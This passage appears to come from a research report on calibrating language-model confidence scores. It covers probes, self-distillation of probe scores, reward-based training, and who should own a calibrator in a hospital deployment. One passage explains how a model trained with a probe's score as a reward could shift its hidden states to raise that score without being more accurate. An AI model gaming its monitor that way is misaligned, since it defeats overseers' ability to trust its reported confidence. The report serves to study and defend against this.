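| Target model | Calibrator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 |
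| Qwen3-32B | Trained on eight other models | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 |

For these models, graded answers from other models were about as useful as the target model's own. The scores also stayed calibrated, unlike Pinocchio's on the four open models. One reason may be that the eight training models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so both new models were probably within the range of ability covered in training. Another may be that the exam was the same, though the test questions were new.

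### A probe that reads another model's text

A deployer can run an open model over the target model's text and probe the open model, so the probe doesn't need the target's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which names, dates and other details in long responses had support. For each model, they trained a probe together with LoRA adapters, which let the model's hidden states change to suit the task. They then used each probe to score text written by the other four models.

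When a probe scored text from another model, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own model. Probes on larger models did better, although they also had more adjustable parameters. Every probe did better on text from smaller models. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well after training on labelled text from Llama 3.1 8B as after training on Mistral's own text, with differences of at most 0.02.

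This lets a deployer use a probe with a closed model, or keep the same probe when the target model changes. However, the deployer has to run the open model over every response as an extra step. The probe also scores individual details, so the deployer would need a rule for combining those scores into one for the whole response. The labels were also noisy. Claude's labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases, and in a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

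### How many answers to grade

If the ranking seems intact, about 100 graded answers are a reasonable start, but some of them must be held out to test the new map. Cross-validation, which fits the map on part of the sample and tests it on the rest in rotation, makes better use of a small sample. A deployer who wants a separate map for each subject needs about 100 graded answers for each one.

Checking a strict threshold requires more graded answers. Suppose a deployer delivers the 27% of answers that score above 0.9, and 5% of those are wrong. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only one or two of these errors. To measure the 5% to within two percentage points, the deployer would need to grade about 460 answers from above the threshold. Getting that many from a random sample would require grading about 1,700 answers, so sampling the high-scoring answers separately takes much less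 grading.

Retraining a text calibrator takes thousands of graded answers. When Hayes and colleagues trained calibrators on text questions alone, AUROC was 0.690 with 500 graded answers, 0.730 with 1,000 and 0.791 with 2,500. When they included images, 2,000 examples gave 91% of full performance. Starting from a calibrator that already works on related subjects should require fewer, though Hayes and colleagues did not measure how many. Replacing a linear probe takes fewer graded answers than retraining a text calibrator. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a usable direction with only 160.

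### When nobody can grade the answers

A deployer without graded answers can still calibrate scores to the chance that two responses agree. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) ask the target model each question twice and record 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. They then use isotonic regression to map an existing score, such as the average token probability, to the chance of agreement. After that, scoring a new answer requires only one response.

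Two responses say little about any single question, but across many questions with similar scores, the share of matches estimates how consistent the model's answers are. Zollo and colleagues show that the remaining error at a reported confidence *C* has two parts:

|accuracy − *C*| ≤ |consistency − *C*| + |accuracy − consistency|

More ungraded questions can shrink the gap between consistency and *C*, but not between consistency and accuracy. If a model repeats its answer 90% of the time in some group of questions but is right 60% of the time, the method will output about 0.9 for that group however many ungraded questions the deployer adds.

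Zollo and colleagues report that their method substantially improved calibration to correctness across nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions. They could measure the improvement because those questions have known answers. For legal advice or a strategy memo, the deployer would first need a reliable way to decide whether two responses agree, and even then couldn't measure how often the model's responses agree on a wrong answer. Comparing responses also wouldn't show whether the calibrator still ranks right answers above wrong ones, so the deployer wouldn't know when to retrain it.

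## Can the model be taught to state the calibrator's score itself?

Users of a text-only interface can't access the model's hidden states, so they get a probe's score only if the provider returns it with the answer or the model writes it. A provider could easily return it, but every program between the model and the user would have to pass on an extra number. If the model writes the score as its stated confidence, the score is already part of the text those programs pass on. Someone could train an open model to do this and publish the new weights, so others wouldn't have to repeat the training.

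### The gap between signal and statement

This training could help because a model's stated confidence may not use all the relevant information in its hidden states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. A value of 1 would mean the weights point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but doesn't use this information when it states its confidence.

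Perpendicular directions can still carry related signals. If two numbers in the hidden state were always equal, a probe that used only the first and one that used only the second would have perpendicular weights but identical scores. The cosine between the directions also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions as differences between averages, the cosine reached 0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence and fell as low as −0.63 for a prompt that asked for confidence and an answer together.

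Miao and Ungar also built a method that corrects the model's stated confidence as the model writes it. First, a probe estimates the model's accuracy on the question. Then, in a separate run that asks only for a confidence figure, software raises or lowers that figure by adding a vector to the model's hidden states. They used validation questions to measure how far each vector strength moves the figure, and for each new question they chose the strength that should bring it to the probe's estimate. They averaged 50 steered figures per question. On competition mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

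This method uses more computation than is needed to deliver a score. It requires the probe's estimate before it can start steering, so a provider able to run it could return that estimate directly.

### How Probe-SD trains the model

In probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), Xi and colleagues use their probe only to prepare training data, so the finished model runs without it. They had Qwen3-14B answer each of 15,000 trivia questions 20 times at a high temperature, reasoning first and ending with a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe then scored the responses using the model's hidden state just before the answer.

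Next, software replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, at the end of the response and wherever the reasoning mentioned a confidence figure. The software left the answer unchanged, even if it was wrong. In one response, the model incorrectly named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the software changed the 85 to 66.

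A new number can contradict the text around it, for example when the reasoning includes the phrase "definitely true" and the confidence is now 35. Xi and colleagues discarded responses with conflicting confidence figures and had another model, Gemma 4 31B, rate how well the wording of the others fitted the new number. For each question, they kept the response with a perfect rating whose score was closest to the question's average. This left 14,951 responses, and they trained on 10,000 of them.

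Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B, which has had no instruction or reasoning training, on these responses. Only a few tokens in a long response state the confidence, so they weighted errors on the final number three times as heavily as other errors.

In a variant called Probe-SD-Q, the new number is the average probe score over all 20 responses to the question. Averaging suits the probe, which is much better at detecting which questions the model can answer than at detecting which of its answers to one question are right.

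### What the trained model states

The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. The last three columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, which were not used in training. ConfTuner is a different training method, covered below.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's statement | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
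| Trained on its own unchanged numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Trained on observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing the stated confidences, since training on responses with the original ones barely changed ECE. The probe is still better calibrated than the model trained on its scores. On SimpleQA, the Probe-SD model got 8% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.113, whereas stating zero confidence every time would have given an ECE of 0.08.

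On the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, the trained Probe-SD model did better than the probe. The probe's scores were far too low, with an ECE of 0.398, while the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872. The model had learned to write confidence numbers rather than apply the probe's fixed weights, which may be why its numbers did not fall as the probe's did. Its low ECE is less impressive than it looks, because it got 90% of the problems right.

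The trained model's stated confidences are still not coherent as probabilities. If several answers to a question exclude one another, the model's confidences in them should add up to at most 1. When Xi and colleagues asked about such answers, the total averaged 2.29 for the original model and 1.38 for the trained one. They also used the same prompt for training and testing, so anyone using a different prompt would need to recheck the calibration.

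### Why the probe's scores work as labels

The model can also be trained to state observed accuracy, the share of its responses to a question that are correct. With ten responses per question, observed accuracy estimated the model's true accuracy with a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score. Yet the model trained on observed accuracy had twice the out-of-domain ECE of the model trained on probe scores.

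To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated the order of the labels from their values. When they ranked the training responses by probe score but assigned them values from observed accuracy, the out-of-domain ECE was 0.145. Ranking by accuracy and assigning the probe's values gave 0.233. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how the probe ranks the responses.

Their explanation is that the probe's score depends only on what the hidden state encodes, so a model can learn to reproduce it from the same kind of information. Observed accuracy also reflects differences between questions that aren't encoded in the hidden state, which the model can memorize for the training questions but can't apply to new ones. Consistent with this, the models trained on probe scores reproduced their own training labels more closely than those trained on observed accuracy. The gain was also concentrated in questions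 the model almost never answers correctly, where training on observed accuracy left its confidence too high. The experiment covers only Qwen3-14B, and it assumes that the base version encodes the same information as the model the probe was built for.

Probe scores can also be useful labels for training another probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) describes a probe trained on hidden states from after the answer, and a second predictor trained to estimate the first probe's score from hidden states before the answer. The table gives average AUROC over five open models.

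| Questions | Early probe trained on grades | Early predictor trained on the later probe's scores | Later probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The early predictor works without generating an answer, but it still needs hidden states. Kale reports that it beat an ordinary early probe with as few as 25 training examples. It actually needs more graded answers than that, because the later probe had already learned from the full training set.

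### A training set with no low confidence

Leaving out the questions a model tends to get wrong can ruin this kind of training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for almost every answer. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli turned the number of right answers into a confidence target from 5% (none right) to 95% (all ten right). To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli planned to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right.

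Nearly all of those questions had a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered rules required stopping.

In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. But the model stated either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

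Accuracy on trivia was again about 50%. It fell by the same amount with and without the filter, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. The scores the model was taught to state also ranked answers less well than a probe on the untrained model did. The probe's AUROC was 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer.

Probe-SD's filter has a milder form of the same problem. When Ministral 3 8B was uncertain, its reasoning often included several conflicting confidence figures, so only about 19% of responses with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter. Xi and colleagues rebalanced the training set to include more hard questions and wrong answers, which lowered average ECE across the four question sets from 0.123 to 0.105.

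### Rewarding calibrated statements directly

Training can also use grades to reward a calibrated statement directly, without a probe. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It adds a Brier term to the usual reward for a right answer. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* as the stated confidence, a reward of this kind is:

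reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model receives an average reward of 0.49 for stating 0.70 and about 0.43 for stating 0.95. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.70 in both cases. The model also gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, because the reward for that is 0.

According to Xi and colleagues, Damani's team trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA and reported ECEs of 0.06 on trivia and 0.34 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is three times Probe-SD's, but the models, training questions and versions of SimpleQA all differ. Xi and colleagues also tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout their longest run, although they had done little to tune the method. This may be because a model that nearly always states high confidence produces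 few low numbers for the training to reward.

ConfTuner, which applies a Brier loss to the final confidence number, is a closer comparison. Xi and colleagues trained it on the same model's graded answers to trivia questions. When both methods started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, ConfTuner did better out of domain, with an ECE of 0.125 against Probe-SD's 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.774. Probe-SD was better on trivia, and the ConfTuner figures come from a single run. Still, a developer who already has graded answers may not need a probe to teach a model calibrated confidence.

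ConfTuner trains only the final confidence figure, which can then disagree with the reasoning. About 22% of its responses also gave a figure in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two differed by more than 20 points. In one case, the reasoning put confidence at around 60%, but the final figure was 20. Probe-SD rewrites both figures, and they differed by more than 20 points in 0.1% of the responses that gave both.

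### The cost of losing a separate check

Once the model has been trained with Probe-SD, it can state its confidence without extra software, adding only a few tokens to each response. But its stated confidence is no longer separate evidence from the probe's score, because the model learned its numbers from the probe. A high stated confidence with a low probe score would have been a warning before training. Now the two tend to agree, and on trivia their correlation across questions was 0.91.

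The model also copies the probe's mistakes. The probe gave an average score of 0.67 to wrong options that Qwen3-14B chose regardless of the order in which the options were listed, and the Probe-SD model stated an average of 0.69 on its own mistakes of this kind. A deployer would not catch these errors by comparing the two scores, because they agree.

A probe's score can also stop measuring correctness once it becomes a training target, depending on how the training uses it. In Probe-SD, the probe scores the original model's responses once, and the new model learns to write those fixed scores, so training doesn't reward it for changing its hidden states to raise them. Using the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning would create that incentive, because the model could increase its reward by shifting its hidden states in the direction the probe scores highly, without answering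 correctly more often.

RLCR and ConfTuner don't train against a probe, so they avoid this incentive. But any fine-tuning can change the hidden states enough that a probe trained beforehand no longer works. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Cacioli tested whether a probe remains accurate on the model after training. Miao and Ungar provide only indirect evidence. A steering vector from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could still move the instruction-tuned version's average stated confidence anywhere from 11% to 96%. Instruction training therefore at least partly preserved the direction that controls stated confidence, but it might not preserve the direction that predicts accuracy.

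To test this, researchers could grade a sample of the trained model's answers and score them with both the old probe and a newly fitted one. They should also measure the new probe's AUROC among answers with the same stated confidence. If that AUROC is close to 0.5, the new probe adds almost nothing to the model's stated confidence, and a deployer who wants a second opinion needs another source.

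## Who should own the calibrator in deployment?

Who produces a calibrator's score matters as well as how accurate the score is, because the producer may gain from making it high. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant built on a closed commercial model. The hospital sends text to the provider and gets only text back. A doctor asks whether two drugs interact (the opening example in Hayes and colleagues' paper), and the model confidently gives a wrong answer. A calibrator could send that answer to a pharmacist before the doctor acts on it.

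Suppose also that doctors ask 1,000 questions a week. The calibrator sends 300 of the answers to pharmacists and lets the other 700 through, of which 21 (3%) are wrong.

Owning the calibrator involves five jobs. The first four are training it on graded answers, holding the graded test set used to check whether it works, running it on each new answer, and setting the threshold below which an answer goes to review. The fifth is reporting its failures, such as a wrong answer that scored 0.95, to people who can correct the system or stop using it.

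One organization can do all five tasks, but some combinations are risky. A team that trains a calibrator and holds the test set can adjust it until it does well on those particular answers, even without meaning to. The threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which the team that trains the calibrator may not know.

### What the interfaces return

A probe needs hidden states and P(True) needs token probabilities, so the interface limits which calibrators a customer can run. OpenAI's developer reference lists token probabilities and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning among the extra data a customer can request with an answer, but not hidden states or a correctness score. A customer can send the encrypted reasoning back to the model in a later turn but can't read it, so a text calibrator can't use it.

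Whether the API returns token probabilities depends on the model and the settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message typical of the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (a logprob is the logarithm of a token probability). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use token probabilities as a confidence signal for classification. Both models returned them with reasoning switched off, but not when the developer also required the answer in a fixed data format.

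Google's customers describe similar problems. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities through either of two Google interfaces, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer wrote that token probabilities had stopped working that day for two preview models, and someone replied that they had lost them on 2.5 as well. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that a newer Google interface lacks the settings for requesting token probabilities.

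These are users' reports rather than announcements, and they disagree about Gemini 2.5. They cover only the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series, so anyone using a newer model should test it. Still, they show that a deployer who builds a calibrator on token probabilities needs a fallback.

The hospital can therefore run a text calibrator or persuade the provider to send a score. The choice probably makes little difference to accuracy, because outsiders can predict errors almost as accurately without hidden states, at least when they use only the question. If the hospital ran an open model on its own computers, it would have the hidden states and control when the model is updated, but it would give up the closed model's abilities.

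### Who must declare, test and monitor accuracy

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on accuracy for systems it classes as high-risk. Whether a hospital's assistant falls in that class depends on its intended purpose. If it does, *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also help deployers interpret the output. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life.

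Once the system is in use, the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. *Article 72* requires the provider to monitor performance too, by collecting and analysing data, some of which may come from deployers.

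None of the four articles mentions calibrators or confidence scores. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and this could be read to include confidence scores.

A calibrator also makes accuracy harder to report. Answers that it scores above 0.9 can be far more accurate than the model's answers overall, but they may be only a small share of the total. A provider that reported the accuracy of these high-scoring answers without saying what share of all answers they make up would mislead its customers.

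The Act's definition of "provider", as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds its own high-risk assistant on a commercial model may therefore be the assistant's provider as well as its deployer, even though another company trained the model. The hospital would then have to declare the assistant's accuracy, and to measure it would need graded answers to questions like those its doctors ask.

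Articles 13, 15 and 26 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). For high-risk AI in products covered by existing EU product law, the date is 2 August 2028. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Those standards could settle whether a provider has to report calibration as well as accuracy.

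Article 72 of the Act is not postponed, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are, so Article 72 will probably have little effect before those dates. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use the template to ask for calibration results.

American bank regulators give a fuller account of independent testing. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance describes "effective challenge" as critical review by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the staff who develop a model and those who validate it.

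The guidance treats validation as important for bought models too, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. A bank can validate the model itself or use an outside party, and should keep comparing the model's outputs with what happened. For a calibrator, that would mean comparing its scores with grades of the language model's answers.

Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and it excludes generative AI. It does cover other AI models that turn data into quantitative estimates, which seems to include linear probes. The guidance might therefore cover a bank's calibrator but not the language model it scores. This is also an inference, because the guidance discusses recalibrating models in general but not confidence scores for a language model's answers.

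The exclusion may not last. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced that it and the other two regulators plan to request information about banks' use of generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### Three possible owners

The guidance was written for banks, but a hospital can also separate building from validating when it decides who should own a calibrator. The table compares the provider of the closed model, the hospital, and an independent firm. The last three rows are inferences from each party's position, since neither the four articles nor the bank guidance assigns responsibility for a calibrator.

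| | Provider | Hospital | Independent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Has them | Has none | Needs the provider's permission |
| Grades from actual use | Only if the hospital shares them | Produces them | Only if hospitals share them |
| Notice of model changes | Knows before release | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |
| Gain from high scores | The product looks more reliable | Fewer reviews to pay for | Depends on who pays the firm |
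| Privacy | Already receives the questions | Can keep the grades to itself | May receive another copy of the questions |
| Possible liability | For a misleading score | For delivering an answer without review | For a faulty calibrator or test |

### The provider as owner

If the provider did all five jobs, it would train a probe on its own graded questions, test it on other questions, and run it on every answer. Because the hospital's interface carries only text, the provider would have to write the score into the reply, train the model to state it, or withhold answers that scored below some threshold. The provider would learn about failures from customers' complaints.

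Only the provider of a closed model can fit a probe to it without anyone's permission. The provider also knows when the model is about to change and can refit the calibrator before release, which may be the bigger advantage.

Suppose an update raises the error rate among the hospital's delivered answers from 3% to 8%, while the calibrator's scores stay the same. The hospital has no warning, but its pharmacists check a random 50 of the 700 answers delivered each week. Over four weeks, they would expect to find about 6 errors in 200 answers at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

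If the hospital raises an alarm at 12 errors, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of four-week periods and catch a change of this size nearly nine times in ten. But over those four weeks, doctors will have received about 140 more wrong answers than without the update. With notice and early access, the hospital could test the new version on questions with known answers before any doctor used it.

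A provider that is the calibrator's sole owner has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from high scores. Low scores make its product look unreliable and make its customers pay for more reviews. Suppose its scores triple the true odds that an answer is right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1, which become 12 to 1, or a score of 0.92. That answer passes a threshold of 0.9, although one in five such answers is wrong. This can happen without intent to deceive, for example if the provider fitted the probe on easier questions than doctors ask.

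Customers may leave a provider whose scores are unreliable, but only if somebody outside the company tests the scores. This takes surprisingly few graded answers. If answers scored near 0.92 were right only about 80% of the time, a hospital could detect the problem by grading 100 of them, because a shortfall of about 12 correct answers is too large to blame on chance. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison if the provider holds the only test set.

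The provider is also badly placed to set the threshold, because one threshold for all customers would be wrong for most of them. A threshold of 0.6 might be fine for a quiz app, but a hospital for which one error is as bad as having to review twenty answers needs 0.95.

The provider does have an advantage in learning about failures, because any customer can report them to it. If one hospital finds that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, the provider can warn the others. But it still depends on customers to find and report the errors.

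### The hospital as owner

A hospital can do all five jobs without the provider's cooperation. Hayes and colleagues have released a text calibrator with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They also released code that they say adds uncertainty estimates to an existing program in two lines. Pharmacists can grade answers to the questions that doctors actually ask, and neither a provider nor a public benchmark has those grades.

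The hospital should first run the calibrator without acting on its scores, while pharmacists review every answer. It can then test the scores against the pharmacists' verdicts before any answer goes to a doctor unreviewed. Under the bank guidance, validation also generally comes before first use, and a bank that can't wait limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

After that, the verdicts from routine review become a misleading sample, because pharmacists see only the 300 answers a week that scored low. A calibrator retrained on those verdicts alone can't learn from wrong answers that it scored high. The 50 random checks supply the missing grades, and each should count 14 times in any estimate because it represents 14 delivered answers. Pharmacists should also grade without seeing the score, since a high score might influence them.

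Article 15 addresses a related problem by requiring developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The wording seems broad enough to cover a calibrator that chooses which answers people grade and then learns from those grades, although it may not have been written with calibrators in mind.

A hospital that owns the calibrator also limits who sees its sensitive data. The provider already receives the doctors' questions, but it doesn't need the pharmacists' verdicts, which could reveal how often the hospital's staff receive bad advice. When data protection law requires deployers of high-risk systems to assess privacy risks, they must use the information supplied under Article 13. A hospital that sent its questions to another company for scoring would have to assess that transfer too.

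One objection is that the hospital's interests differ from its patients'. The hospital pays for every review, while a patient bears much of the harm from a wrong answer. If an error costs the hospital as much as ten reviews, its threshold for delivering an answer without review is a score of 0.9. If including the harm to the patient makes an error equivalent to fifty reviews, the threshold should be 0.98. A hospital that counted only its own costs would deliver answers scoring between 0.9 and 0.98 that should all go to a pharmacist.

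The hospital can reduce this conflict by having clinicians who don't manage the review budget decide how heavily to weigh an error, and by publishing the threshold. The hospital would still be under pressure to save money, but outsiders could see what it has assumed. They couldn't if the provider withheld answers using a hidden threshold.

The hospital will find it harder to get notice of model changes. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any maintenance, such as software updates, and any changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system. It sets no notice period for unplanned changes to a model that the provider hosts, so the hospital would have to negotiate one or pay for access to a fixed version.

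A hospital that chooses the calibrator, tests it, and decides to deliver answers without review may also carry most of the blame when something goes wrong. How a court would divide liability depends on local law and the contracts. As evidence, the hospital should record the question, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and the calibrator for each answer. The duty to keep logs under Article 26 covers only logs that the deployer controls, so a hospital whose calibrator runs elsewhere should ask for copies.

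Small clinics may not be able to do any of this well. A clinic that asks 20 questions a week would need more than a year to collect 1,500 answers, even if a pharmacist graded every one, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

### An independent firm as owner

An independent firm could pool graded answers from hospitals that each have too few to train a calibrator. If ten hospitals each graded 250 answers, the firm would have 2,500, roughly enough to train a text calibrator. The firm could train one calibrator for all ten hospitals, test it on held-out answers, and warn every hospital when one of them found a failure. It could also compare models from competing providers, which no provider is likely to do impartially.

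The firm starts with less than either of the others because it has no access to the model's hidden states, has no patients of its own, and learns about model changes only when its customers do. A provider could let the firm fit a probe on the provider's computers and export only the scores, which would protect the model's internals. This would need a special agreement, because OpenAI's list of extra outputs doesn't offer it to ordinary customers.

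Hospitals might also refuse to share their patients' questions. They could instead run the firm's software on their own computers and send back only scores and grades. The firm could then measure AUROC and calibration at each hospital, but it couldn't retrain a text calibrator without the text. A hospital that wants to benefit from pooled training therefore has to accept some loss of privacy, although it can remove names and dates first.

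The firm's independence depends partly on who pays it. A provider that pays for a test can choose a lenient tester, or commission several tests and publish the best result. Suppose a calibrator's true AUROC is 0.80, and the provider commissions five separate tests, each using 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The best of the five results will average about 0.85, even if every tester is honest. Bond issuers have the same incentive because they usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, though applying this comparison to calibrators is an inference.

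If hospitals paid the firm, the provider would lose its influence, though hospitals also like scores that let them review fewer answers. A fixed fee would help, as would requiring the firm to publish every test it runs, including those the customer would rather keep private. If it published all five results in the example, readers could average them and get a figure close to the true 0.80.

If the firm trains a calibrator, sells it and also runs the only test of it, it has the same conflict of interest as the provider, even though it is independent of both the provider and the hospital. The bank guidance describes this kind of conflict within a single bank, between the groups that develop and validate a model. It also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' place in the organization. By that standard, pharmacists who had no part in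 building a calibrator could test it well, and might test it better than an outside company with a product to sell.

### The provider's score and the hospital's test

The five jobs can also go to different parties. In a mixed arrangement, the provider trains a probe, runs it, and returns its score with each answer. The hospital tests the scores against grades that the provider hasn't seen. The table shows who would do each job in the hospital under the four arrangements.

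| Job | Provider owns | Hospital owns | Firm owns | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the calibrator | Provider, on its own questions | Hospital, starting from a published calibrator | Firm, on several hospitals' answers | Provider |
| Hold the test set | Provider | Pharmacists who did not build the calibrator | Firm | Hospital |
| Run the calibrator | Provider | Hospital | Firm, or its software at the hospital | Provider |
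| Set the threshold | Provider, for all customers | Hospital's clinicians | Firm | Hospital's clinicians |
| Report failures | Provider, from complaints | Hospital, to the provider | Firm, to all its customers | Hospital to provider, provider to all customers |

This arrangement uses the provider's hidden states and its knowledge of coming updates, without requiring the hospital to trust the scores. It also removes most of what the provider could gain by inflating them. If the provider triples the odds of every answer, the hospital will find from its graded sample that answers scored 0.92 are right 80% of the time, and recalibration will turn 0.92 back into 0.80. The provider can still gain from inflating scores on rare kinds of question, because the hospital's sample will include few of them.

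The hospital can't keep test questions from the provider, because the provider has to run the model on them to compute probe scores. But it can keep secret the grades and which questions belong to the test. The weekly random checks do this without extra effort, because the hospital chooses which answers to check after it has received their scores. A fixed set of test questions is less safe, since a provider could recognize questions that come back after every update.

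The provider could also change or withdraw the score without warning, as some of Google's customers say happened with token probabilities. The hospital would notice a withdrawn score because its requests would return an error, but it may not notice for weeks if a refitted probe returns different scores in the same format. The hospital should therefore ask for a version number with every score, and for a period in which the provider returns scores from both the old and new probes.

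A text calibrator running on the hospital's own computers provides a backup. It also gives an early warning, because the hospital can compare the two scores on all 1,000 answers each week without grading any of them. If scores that usually agree suddenly diverge, something has probably changed, although pharmacists would need to grade some of the disputed answers to learn which score got worse. The comparison would miss an update that made both scores less accurate in the same way.

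The hospital can also run both the provider's probe and its own text calibrator and compare their AUROCs on the same graded answers. If the probe is no better, the hospital loses little by using its own calibrator, and it avoids relying on the provider for both the answer and the judgment of whether that answer is correct.

The hospital can't use the mixed arrangement until the provider adds a score, because its current interface returns only text. In the meantime, the hospital can run a text calibrator and keep control of the test set and the threshold. If the provider later returns a score, only the training and running of the calibrator have to move to the provider, and the hospital will already have the graded answers it needs to test the new score.
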